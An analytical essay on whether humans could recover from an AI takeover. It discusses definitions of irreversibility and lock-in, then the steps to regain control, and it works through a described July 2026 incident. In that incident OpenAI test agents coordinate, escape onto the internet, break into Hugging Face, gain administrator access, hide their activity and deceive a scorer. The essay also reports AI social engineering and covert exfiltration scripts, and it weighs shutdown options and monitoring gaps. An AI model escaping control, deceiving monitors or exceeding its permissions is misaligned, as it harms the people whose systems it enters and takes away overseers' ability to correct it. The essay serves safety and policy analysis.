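Failed attempts do not prove that recovery is impossible. Stix and colleagues quote the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy plan that describes loss of control as an AI system becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". "All human efforts" could mean all the efforts people make or all the efforts they could make. In the seizure, one of the six test cases, every attempt to stop the AI systems fails. This is strong evidence that no attempt would succeed, but a method nobody has tried might still work.

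Recovery can also be possible but require sacrifices people will not accept. Bengio and colleagues include both this case and impossible recovery in the same definition. But the sacrifices required can change. A country that refuses to cut power to its hospitals this year might buy generators and cut it next year. If officials had classed recovery as impossible, they might never have bought the generators.

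The answer is less clear when people can regain power only if the AI agrees. Suppose the AI systems in the kind government might resign if citizens asked them to in a referendum. If they always would, the citizens could remove them after all, which the test case rules out. If they would consider the request and decide for themselves, the citizens could only ask. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a long analysis of whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, suggests a useful way to describe the difference. An institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. A government that only a vote could remove would be extremely stable, but its voters would still control it.

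So we should distinguish the chance that an AI hands power back from the chance that humans take it back. A prisoner whose jailer might release him on a whim has some chance of getting out, perhaps a good one, but he has no means of escape. Similarly, the people under Bales's temporary AI rulers get power back without having had a route to regain it.

Finally, people may be able to regain control and never try. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan, while it was fairly isolated, almost completely suppressed the use of guns. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 gave the Japanese government a reason to rearm, and it did. Japan could presumably have rearmed earlier but had not wanted to. The handover could work this way if voters could still take decisions back from AI systems but saw no reason to. People might even be content with a bad arrangement. The philosopher Toby Ord calls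 this a "desired dystopia", which *What is lock-in*, a comparison of definitions, describes as a world that people want although it falls far short of what they could have had.

Whether such cases count as irreversible depends on whether the term refers to people's ability to change the outcome or to how likely the outcome is to last. Ord uses the first sense in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". In an interview quoted in *What is lock-in*, Finnveden uses the second, saying a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, whether or not anyone could change it.

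Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's definition because it requires deciding which options each party has, which is often difficult. An AI system could have the codes that would return power to humans but be built so that it would never want to use them. It isn't clear whether that system has the option of returning power.

"No route" is a claim about ability, so it depends on how likely the humans in question would be to succeed if they seriously tried. On this reading, the handover is recoverable as long as a determined electorate could reverse it, even if no electorate ever does. A single voter could not reverse it alone. If the AI systems shape public opinion so thoroughly that no electorate could come to want a reversal, the distinction between being unable and being unwilling is no longer very useful.

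### "Permanent" in definitions of existential catastrophe

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the word "permanent". In 2013 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop well. Toby Ord's 2020 definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", leaves out "permanent", though "destruction" also suggests a loss that cannot be reversed.

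Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already tested Bostrom's wording on two imaginary regimes. In one, a totalitarian government takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that escape is impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. Under a definition based only on extinction, the catastrophe occurs at the eruption. Under Bostrom's, it occurs when the regime takes hold, which is when most of the harm is done.

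In the other case, a totalitarian government takes over and humanity has "only a slight chance" of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition does not settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. It would be strange to deny that it is one, because it is just the sort of thing people want to prevent. But if people call it one and humanity then escapes, they have called something permanent that was not.

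Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they drop permanence from the definition. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. They use "value" to mean whatever people care about.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works this out in more detail. She measures a loss against what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately and painlessly. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

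E(before) − E(after) > α × (E(before) − E(extinction))

where E is the expected value of the future and α is a large fraction. She thinks 90% would be a reasonable choice for α, and so would 50%.

Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 100 if humans stay free, 0 if they die out at once and 5 if they live under the regime for ever. If the chance of escape is 10%, the expected value after the regime takes over is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. Humanity has lost 85.5 out of 100, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. If the chance of escape later disappears, the expected value falls from 14.5 to 5, a loss of about two-thirds of what was left. With α at 50%, this is another existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that such a case counts as two. If humanity escaped instead, the expected value would rise to 100. They call such an event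 an existential eucatastrophe, from J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story.

Expected value is a better guide than permanence to how bad an event is, but it doesn't measure whether humans can regain control. With a 10% chance of escape, the regime is terrible but not irrecoverable if the threshold is 1%. Nobody can ever remove the kind government, but if life under it is worth 90 out of 100, it is far from an existential catastrophe.

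The two ideas also differ in whose interests count. Convergence Analysis's *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. Greaves goes further and says that if an intelligent, sentient AI replaced humans as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. It could still be an irrecoverable loss of control for humans.

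Four objections say that the idea of an irrecoverable loss of control is useless even with its settings filled in.

### "The boundary is vague"

A line at a 1% chance of recovery is arbitrary, because a 1.1% chance is not meaningfully different from a 0.9% chance. The lines in related concepts are arbitrary too. Greaves admits that her α is vague or arbitrary and thinks it should be, because the idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Stix and colleagues say that none of the boundaries between their grades of loss of control is exact.

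Vague words can still be useful. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are. Similarly, humans could clearly recover from the contained escape but not from extinction. Where a law or treaty needs a sharp line, its drafters can choose one, as they do for speed limits. An analyst can often avoid drawing a line by estimating the chance of recovery instead.

The objection would be more damaging if most realistic takeovers fell near the boundary. If the chance of recovery were usually between 0.5% and 5%, sorting cases into recoverable and irrecoverable would throw away most of the information. Nobody knows whether the chance would usually fall in that range, because no AI takeover has happened yet.

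### "Nobody could verify it"

A claim that a loss is permanent covers the whole future, so nobody can confirm it. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship that relies on AI. An observer writing soon after it took power might reasonably call it an existential catastrophe, but could not be certain, because there would always be some chance that the dictatorship turned out to be short-lived. Even many failed revolts would not prove that the loss was permanent, since a later one could succeed.

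Doctors have the same problem when they call a disease incurable. They mean that almost no patient recovers with the treatments available, which is enough for the patient to make decisions, even though doctors cannot check every treatment anyone will ever invent. The evidence is weaker for AI, because doctors have seen many patients and nobody has seen an AI takeover of humanity. Estimates of the chance of recovery should therefore have wide margins of error, but this uncertainty does not make the claim meaningless.

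It also matters whether "the chance of recovery" means the chance given people's evidence or the actual chance. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has locked in permanently, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else has good reason to hope that the resistance will win within their lifetimes. Recovery is likely given their evidence, but the actual chance is close to zero.

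Suppose these citizens now find proof of the lock-in in an archive. The catastrophe seems to have happened when the dictators took power, and the discovery seems to be only bad news about it. But one obvious way to calculate expected value is to work out how good the future is likely to be *given that* the citizens find the proof. The result is much worse than before, so the discovery itself looks like a catastrophe. Greaves suggests instead calculating what the discovery would cause, a method she calls counterfactual imaging. Finding a document does not strengthen the dictators' technology, so it would not lower the value of the future.

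Greaves also considers using objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. The chances given by fundamental physics won't work, because if physics is deterministic, whatever is going to happen already has a probability of 1. But in the everyday sense, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if the motion of its atoms already determines how it will land. Political events may have chances of this everyday kind too. John F. Kennedy put the risk of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis somewhere between one in three and even. Greaves acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly which level of description should supply these chances.

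Finnveden and colleagues take a similar approach to lock-in. They imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one and knows far more than any human, but still treats things like the weather as random. They use the probability this observer would give.

The phrase "no route" fits chances of this kind best, because people can be wrong about whether they have a route. They may keep fighting with no chance of regaining control, like the citizens under Greaves's dictatorship, or give up while they could still succeed. The second mistake is more dangerous, because a population that wrongly believes its loss is permanent can make it permanent by no longer trying.

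### "Humanity never had control"

Chin and colleagues cite a 2021 work by Lee for the objection that people cannot lose control because they never had it. Nobody controls the world economy, governments end up in wars that none of them wanted, and most people have little influence over their own country, let alone civilisation.

Control comes in degrees, so this reply works only against the claim that humanity had complete control and was about to lose all of it. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, as Chin and colleagues propose, humanity has sometimes had it on a very large scale. In the twentieth century governments decided to eradicate smallpox, and by 1980 the disease was gone. If AI systems could veto any such project, humans would have lost some of the control they once had, even though they could never prevent every war.

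Most of these achievements were the work of particular governments and organisations, and no institution sets goals for humanity as a whole. So it is often clearer to say that electorates, states or scientific bodies would lose control than to say that humanity would.

The objection is stronger for people who already have almost no say in how they are governed. If AI systems replaced a dictator, most of his subjects would lose little control, because they had little to begin with. But they might lose the chance of gaining some later. Dictators grow old, quarrel with their generals and sometimes lose wars. AI rulers might do none of these things, and then the subjects would be worse off even if their daily lives stayed the same.

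### "Nothing lasts for ever"

Every empire so far has fallen or changed beyond recognition, so it would be odd if AI rule were the one exception. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century.

Rule can end without anyone regaining power. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a perfect surveillance state, the regime ends only because a volcano kills everybody. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, which will end any government on Earth without returning power to the people it governed. An AI takeover is reversible only if AI rule would end in time, and in a way that put humans back in charge.

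Finnveden and colleagues argue that past governments fell for identifiable reasons, and that AGI could remove those reasons. By AGI they mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument does not require AI far more capable than people.

Governments change partly because nobody can preserve their founders' aims exactly. People still read the Bible, but they cannot ask its writers about problems those writers never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understood the institution's goals in detail and consult it about each new problem, restarting it from the original copy each time so that earlier cases would not change it.

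Stored data can decay, but error correction deals with this. In the simplest method, the institution keeps several copies and uses the version most of them share. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage in some period. With three copies, at least two must fail before the majority is wrong, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. The institution can then replace the damaged copies before the next period. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a meteorite could destroy them all if they were in one building. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread them around the world, and eventually through space.

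Rulers also die, and their successors want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, reported by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests a smaller effect, with the average dictator staying in power only four years longer if nobody aged. AI systems would not age, and with enough copies they could also survive accidents and assassinations.

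The last reason is opposition, at home or abroad. Most coups need soldiers or officials to take part or stand aside, and AI systems that shared the institution's goals would do neither. A popular revolt would face a government that needed nothing from the population and could watch all of it. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one AI system assigned to each person. They note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight specialised chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, and they expect the price to fall a long way. They doubt that control would need to go this far. If the institution also governed the whole world, there would be no foreign army to defeat it the way the Allies defeated Hitler, and its officials would have no richer neighbour to envy.

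They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They are most confident that the institution could store its goals and fend off disruption, and less confident that AI systems would stay faithful to those goals. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with an alien civilisation.

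Their claim is about what is feasible, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would want such an institution. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself, which may never happen.

### Would the argument apply to AI rulers?

The lock-in argument is about institutions that people deliberately build, using AI that does what they intend. Finnveden and colleagues say they will not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after AI systems had taken over. So the argument makes permanent AI rule more plausible, but it does not automatically apply to an AI seizure of control.

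The human founders in the argument can keep goals stable by solving a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. They have time to use slow and expensive methods because the institution can stop anyone else from running rival AI systems. AI systems that had seized power would have their own alignment problem, because they would need copies and successors that kept their goals. If their developers had accidentally given them the wrong goals, it is not obvious that the systems would do much better with their successors. They might avoid the problem by never building successors, but then they would have to rule with the abilities they already had.

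Even without successors, an AI system's goals could drift as it learns about the world, which it must do in order to act. In humans, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI systems are similar, learning new facts may change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting the systems often, having fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and putting important decisions to a vote among copies that have heard the arguments in different orders. An institution that was very worried about drift could ban philosophy or stop technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift.

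Humans could stay out of power even if their AI rulers' goals changed. Chinese dynasties rose and fell for two thousand years, and a few of their founders were born peasants, but peasants as a group stayed out of power. AI rulers might similarly change their goals every few centuries without ever returning control to humans. AI rule is permanent in the sense that matters here as long as humans remain excluded, which makes permanence easier to achieve than Finnveden and colleagues' lock-in of values, which requires a particular set of goals to last.

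The same point weakens the hope that humans could regain control if AI systems split into factions. Rivalry would undermine the assumption of a single dominant institution, and humans might gain something by helping one side, but they might also regret it. The Aztec empire fell to Spanish conquistadors and their native allies, and the allies then lived under Spanish rule. For humans to regain control this way, an AI faction would have to need their help enough to give them real power in return, and then keep the bargain after it had won.

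An AI might also hand power back. The kind of institution Finnveden and colleagues describe pursues its values until something outside stops it or the values themselves imply that it should stop. A system built to govern during an emergency could resign when the emergency ended. Another might come to care about human self-government, or decide that ruling humans was no longer worth the effort. These possibilities mean that no AI rule is certain to last, but they don't justify expecting it to end, since there is little evidence about what AI rulers would want. In the meantime, people would depend on a decision that was not theirs to make.

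AI rule could plausibly meet the description, if not forever, then for far longer than any human government has lasted. The case is stronger for a unified set of AI systems that already runs the economy than for competing systems that still depend on human workers. Nobody has shown that an AI takeover would produce the first situation rather than the second.

### Small chances and long periods

Whether a takeover counts as irreversible can depend entirely on the period considered. Suppose people under AI rule have a 2% chance of regaining control each year, for as long as the rule lasts. The chance that they fail every year for a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so their chance of regaining control within the century is about 87%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, their chance over the century is only about 1%.

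In the third row of the table, the chance is 2% in the first year and halves every year after that. All the figures are invented.

| Chance of recovery each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 18% | 87% | Almost certain | Certain |
| 0.01%, constant | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | Certain |
| 2% at first, halving every year | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

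The "nothing lasts for ever" objection works for the first two rows. If the yearly chance of regaining control stays constant, however small, humanity will eventually regain it if it survives long enough. At 0.01% a year this could easily take thousands of years, so such a takeover would be irrecoverable for everyone now alive, though not for their distant descendants.

The objection fails in the third row. The yearly chance of regaining control starts at 2% and halves each year, so the yearly chances never add up to more than 4%, and the chance of ever regaining control cannot exceed that total. The chance of having regained control reaches about 3.5% after three years, and the rest of the future adds less than half a percentage point.

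So whether AI rule could be permanent depends less on how small the yearly chance of recovery is than on whether that chance keeps shrinking fast enough. Finnveden and colleagues describe how it might: an institution could first invest enough to last a few decades, then use those decades to make itself safe for a few centuries, and so on. Recovery would also get harder as the people who remember how to run things without AI grew old. But the chance could rise for a while if, for example, the AI systems neglected their defences or humans found a new weakness in them. A constant yearly chance and one that halves are both assumptions, and the real chance would not follow a neat curve.

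### One failure or many

People can try again after a failure they recover from. Suppose that developers release a powerful new generation of AI 20 times, and each release has an independent 10% chance of causing a failure. If the failures are irrecoverable, humanity stays in control only if all 20 releases go well. The chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance that humans permanently lose control.

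If people can recover from every failure, the same 10% risk produces two failures in 20 releases on average. These may be very bad, but humans are still in control at the end. People can also learn from what went wrong. If developers learned enough from each failure to halve the risk from then on, the average would fall from two failures to about 1.4. The contained escape allowed some of this learning, since investigators could examine how the agents had communicated and what they had tried to hide.

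After an irrecoverable failure, nobody can apply the lesson, so developers have to do the safety work beforehand, without having seen the failure they are trying to prevent. The work also has to be very good. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% per release would raise the chance of getting through all 20 releases from 12% to 82%. Raising that chance to 95% would require cutting the risk to about 1 in 400 per release.

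Reducing a risk that far might require developers to delay useful products for years or not release them at all. If the failures turned out to be recoverable, much of that sacrifice would have been unnecessary. Treating every AI accident as potentially irreversible would be a mistake.

But nobody has to prove that failures are irrecoverable before taking the possibility into account. In the example with a 10% risk, someone who thought there was only an even chance that failures were irrecoverable should still put the chance of permanently losing control at 44%.

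## What would let humans regain control, and what would stop them

People who lose control of an AI system must complete six steps to regain it: notice the loss, agree to act, find the system, stop it, keep society running without it, and prevent a recurrence. Failure at any step can defeat the whole effort. If each step had a 90% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. People can often retry a failed step, which improves the odds unless the AI system uses the delay to make the next attempt harder.

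Nobody has had to recover from an AI takeover, so plans for the later steps rest mostly on conjecture. But two companies went through much of the sequence on a small scale in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which the contained escape is modeled on.

### The July attack as a test of recovery

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August 2026. The company had switched off some safeguards for the hacking tests that led to the attack, and had meant each agent to work alone. Staff from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

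Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Philipp Dubach, who relays Hugging Face's timeline on his website.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
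| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
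| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version |

Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they entered its live systems. At OpenAI, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to the shutdown. It is unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack. METR's investigators found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, after which activity wound down, but they could not establish why.

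Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a larger loss of control at a conference in November 2026. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". He said the escaped agents had come back and taken control of a large part of the company.

The published record supports only some of this. OpenAI acknowledges that on 19 July agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers that supported its virtual machines, and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. But OpenAI has not said what share of its computing the cluster represented, and METR's investigators did not examine this part of the incident. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. "Came back" is also imprecise, because these agents ran on a different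 model from the one that drove the attack and used keys left over from the earlier activity.

Agents with administrator access did not lock OpenAI out, either. Within hours its staff were stopping the tests and deleting an administrator account that an agent had created. OpenAI did lose exclusive control of part of its network, which is serious, but these documents do not show that agents took over much of the company's computing.

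### Noticing the loss

People can notice a loss of control only if they get some signal that an AI system is acting outside its limits and someone understands what the signal means. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team at the company had seen an agent using a message board in May, but the leaders who dealt with the 5 July alert did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

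*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies heavily on tests that developers run themselves, with few independent checks, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Anyone can also run and modify an openly released model with little oversight.

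This step is harder when agents act quickly. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. During that delay, which would be acceptable in many office emergencies, agents read the stored secrets and gained their deepest access to OpenAI's network.

OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because its researchers improved their monitoring using the kinds of behaviour they had found in this incident. A system that behaved in unfamiliar ways, or whose written reasoning did not reveal its plans, would be harder to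 catch.

### Agreeing to act

On 27 June OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking test, but did not think it justified a shutdown and advised that the test could continue. Somani and colleagues found that companies had no consistent approach to escalating such problems, and no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend agreed procedures, regular drills and protection for whistleblowers, and want governments to consider making developers report incidents.

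The threshold for ordering a shutdown is hard to set because the two possible mistakes have such different costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down a national network for a day costs $2 billion and leaving a rogue AI system loose costs $1 trillion. If the shutdown is sure to work, it is worth ordering whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 in 500. But a government that shut the network down at every 1-in-500 chance would mostly be responding to false alarms, and after ten of them the public might not tolerate another. In a real emergency, people would also dispute both cost estimates.

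Governments would also have to agree on who was responsible. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and correct attribution emerged as central to the international response. The July attack raised the same problem. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after the public disclosure. In five days, a government might blame a hostile state that wasn't responsible and retaliate against it.

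Even governments that agreed on the facts might not act together. One might depend more heavily on the AI system than others, or hope to keep using it after rival countries had shut it down. Copies could keep running in any country that refused to join the shutdown, so a few refusals might be enough to make it fail.

An AI system could also try to persuade people not to act. Hindustan Times reports that in August the UK AI Security Institute found 19 instances of models using social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access), 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that models sometimes try manipulation without being told to. Persuading a cabinet to leave a dangerous system running would be much harder, but an AI system might only need to persuade one person who has the right password.

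### Locating the systems

Responders need to find the machine where the trouble started, any other copies of the AI system, and the accounts and programs it has created. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue system trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to whatever servers it could reach.

OpenAI had trouble with this step on its own computers. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages. They found another version of the model six days after reporting that the whole model family had been shut down. A government searching thousands of companies' machines would presumably do worse.

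Stopping an AI system does not undo what it has already done. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package during a test, and real systems installed it. Switching off Mythos 5 would not remove the package from those computers.

METR's investigators had so many records to search that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some relevant activity was missing from their data, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. In a larger emergency, people might have to rely on AI to find other AI systems, and they could trust the results only if they had some way to check them.

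### Stopping them

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) is about what to do once prevention has failed. It adopts the definition of loss of control in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and divides it into two cases. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for doing it, but if it is impossible, they can only change the conditions beforehand.

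Gruetzemacher further divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In adversarial cases, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In accidental cases, people lose control through the way many systems interact, or because they have become too dependent on AI to turn it off. For adversarial cases, he proposes an escalating series of measures that officials authorise one by one and keep in place until they have verified the threat is gone. For accidental cases, he proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt share trading during a crash or shut down an overheating nuclear reactor.

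Three classes of severity determine how drastic the measures are.

| Class | If an AI system is resisting | If the loss is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them | Automatic kill switches and human approval at set points |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying access to computing | Emergency shutdowns and network divisions within a country |
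| 2 | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

Class 0 is an odd fit because its measures disrupt at most one data centre, and developers can sometimes apply them without help, yet Gruetzemacher allows that regaining control in such cases may still be extremely costly. The July attack required measures of roughly this class but falls outside the definition he adopts. Circuit breakers are better suited to sudden failures than to long dependence, where cutting off the AI may remove a service that nothing else can provide.

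The measures work by attacking the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity supply that an AI system needs to operate. Physical force is therefore one of humanity's main advantages, as long as humans are the ones who have it. A system that controlled armed robots and its own power supply could defend itself, and in the seizure the AI systems do so successfully. Even an unarmed system would give responders no obvious target if it were spread across millions of household computers.

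Gruetzemacher argues that better preparation can make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though with extremely heavy losses. For example, engineers could fit power stations with manual shutdown controls, or build robots that cannot act without a cryptographic code that humans hold. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very capable AI system could not overcome. The AI would then have to depend more on persuading people, which might fail or expose it. On this view, whether a takeover is irreversible depends partly on how people built their infrastructure, as well as on how capable the AI is.

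People may not know during an emergency whether they can still regain control. A response plan is therefore worth having even for cases that seem hopeless, although Gruetzemacher's scheme assigns no response to cases where regaining control is impossible.

In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three drastic ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The first is to explode a nuclear weapon far above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids across a wide area. The second is to shut down the whole internet. The third is to release specialised AI tools, such as a "hunter-killer" that finds and deletes the rogue system, or "digital vermin" that multiply until they use up the computing power it needs.

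| Option | Reach | Cost | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | The area in line of sight of each explosion, so global coverage needs many | Loss of power and electronics that people depend on, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Some equipment may survive |
| Global internet shutdown | In principle, every connected machine | Devastating economic damage | The internet has no central switch, and copies can keep running on machines that are offline |
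| Specialised AI tools | Wherever the tools can spread | Possible damage to the systems they enter | The tools are hypothetical and might themselves be hard to control |

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of the three reliable. Gruetzemacher notes that a partial internet shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, though the AI would probably keep spreading. He adds that a hunter-killer might need to be as unconstrained as the AI it hunted, and that Vermeer was unsure whether digital vermin could compete with a rogue AI. Because such tools could not quickly cut a rogue AI off from power or computing, Gruetzemacher would use them mainly to clean up after people had done so.

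The July attack suggests another weakness in hunter-killers. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted permission with a six-minute deadline. A hunter-killer that trusted other agents this readily might end up working for its target.

Vermeer considered only options that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and with global reach, so his findings do not show that humanity would be helpless. Shutting down particular data centres, or having many countries act together, would be less dramatic and might work better. The study is mainly a warning against assuming that someone could just turn off the internet.

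### Keeping society running

The ability to shut down an AI system is of little use if people cannot survive the shutdown. Gruetzemacher expects the most severe measures to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve them for an imminent threat to human control as a whole, because the damage would be nearly certain. An AI system that ran hospitals and power grids might never need to resist a shutdown, since the people who depended on it would be reluctant to turn it off.

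Reserves make it easier to decide to disconnect a country's networks. Suppose responders need ten days to clear an AI system out of those networks, but the shops have only five days of food that they can distribute without them. The government would have to reconnect the networks halfway through the job, whereas twelve days of food would let it finish. Ten days is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI, a single company, took that long to get from its alert on 19 July to the last version of the model.

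Gruetzemacher recommends preparing backup power and supplies of food and medicine, partly because officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they think the country can survive it. In another RAND publication, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of any national AI strategy. Backup supplies would also help in a storm or an ordinary software failure, so they are worth having even if an AI takeover never happens.

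Gruetzemacher also hopes that preparation would deter AI systems from attempting a takeover, because they would be less sure of succeeding. Deterrence would work only on a system that weighed its chances and had something to lose by failing. He admits that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

The July attack provides almost no evidence about this step. OpenAI could shut down the main model involved because it was an internal research prototype that only a few staff used. Even so, the company put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards, and reported significant costs and delays. A hospital that had replaced half its staff with AI would find it much harder to shut that AI down. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. The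 banks will also need a way to do the agents' work after stopping them.

### Preventing a recurrence

People may stop an AI system and then lose control again when they restore the services they shut down. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which halts the immediate danger, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. A contained system might have left dormant copies that would restart when conditions returned to normal. People could prevent this by making the restrictions permanent or replacing the affected machines, but he doubts they would accept the expense unless the damage had already been enormous.

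OpenAI's first attempt at recovery shows how containment without neutralisation can fail. After the alert on 5 July, staff removed the exposed credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. They resumed testing two days later, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet. The repairs fixed particular weaknesses in the network but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for such weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers later found that training had rewarded this tendency.

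After the second attempt, OpenAI went further, locking up the model's weights and stopping all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Finding out why an AI system misbehaved can take longer than stopping it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer losing money every day would be tempted to restart the system before the investigation was finished.

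Training that corrects one fault in a model can also introduce another, so developers still have to check for new faults. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

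One company also cannot prevent a recurrence everywhere. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including openly released ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A second incident might begin somewhere with weaker monitoring and no legal duty to report it.

### Would the same methods work on more capable systems?

The July attack shows that people can contain a large group of AI agents that work together, find unknown security flaws and break into a well-defended company. That was not obvious beforehand. But the circumstances favoured the defenders, because the agents were running in tests that OpenAI could stop. OpenAI's report also describes the agents using outside machines to store data and relay requests, but does not mention any transfer of the model itself.

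The agents also weren't trying to survive. They were trying to get a passing score, mostly by deceiving the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. Containing them shows that the controls worked in this case, but not how well they would work against an agent that had planned around them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, she says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was struck by the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to hide what they had done.

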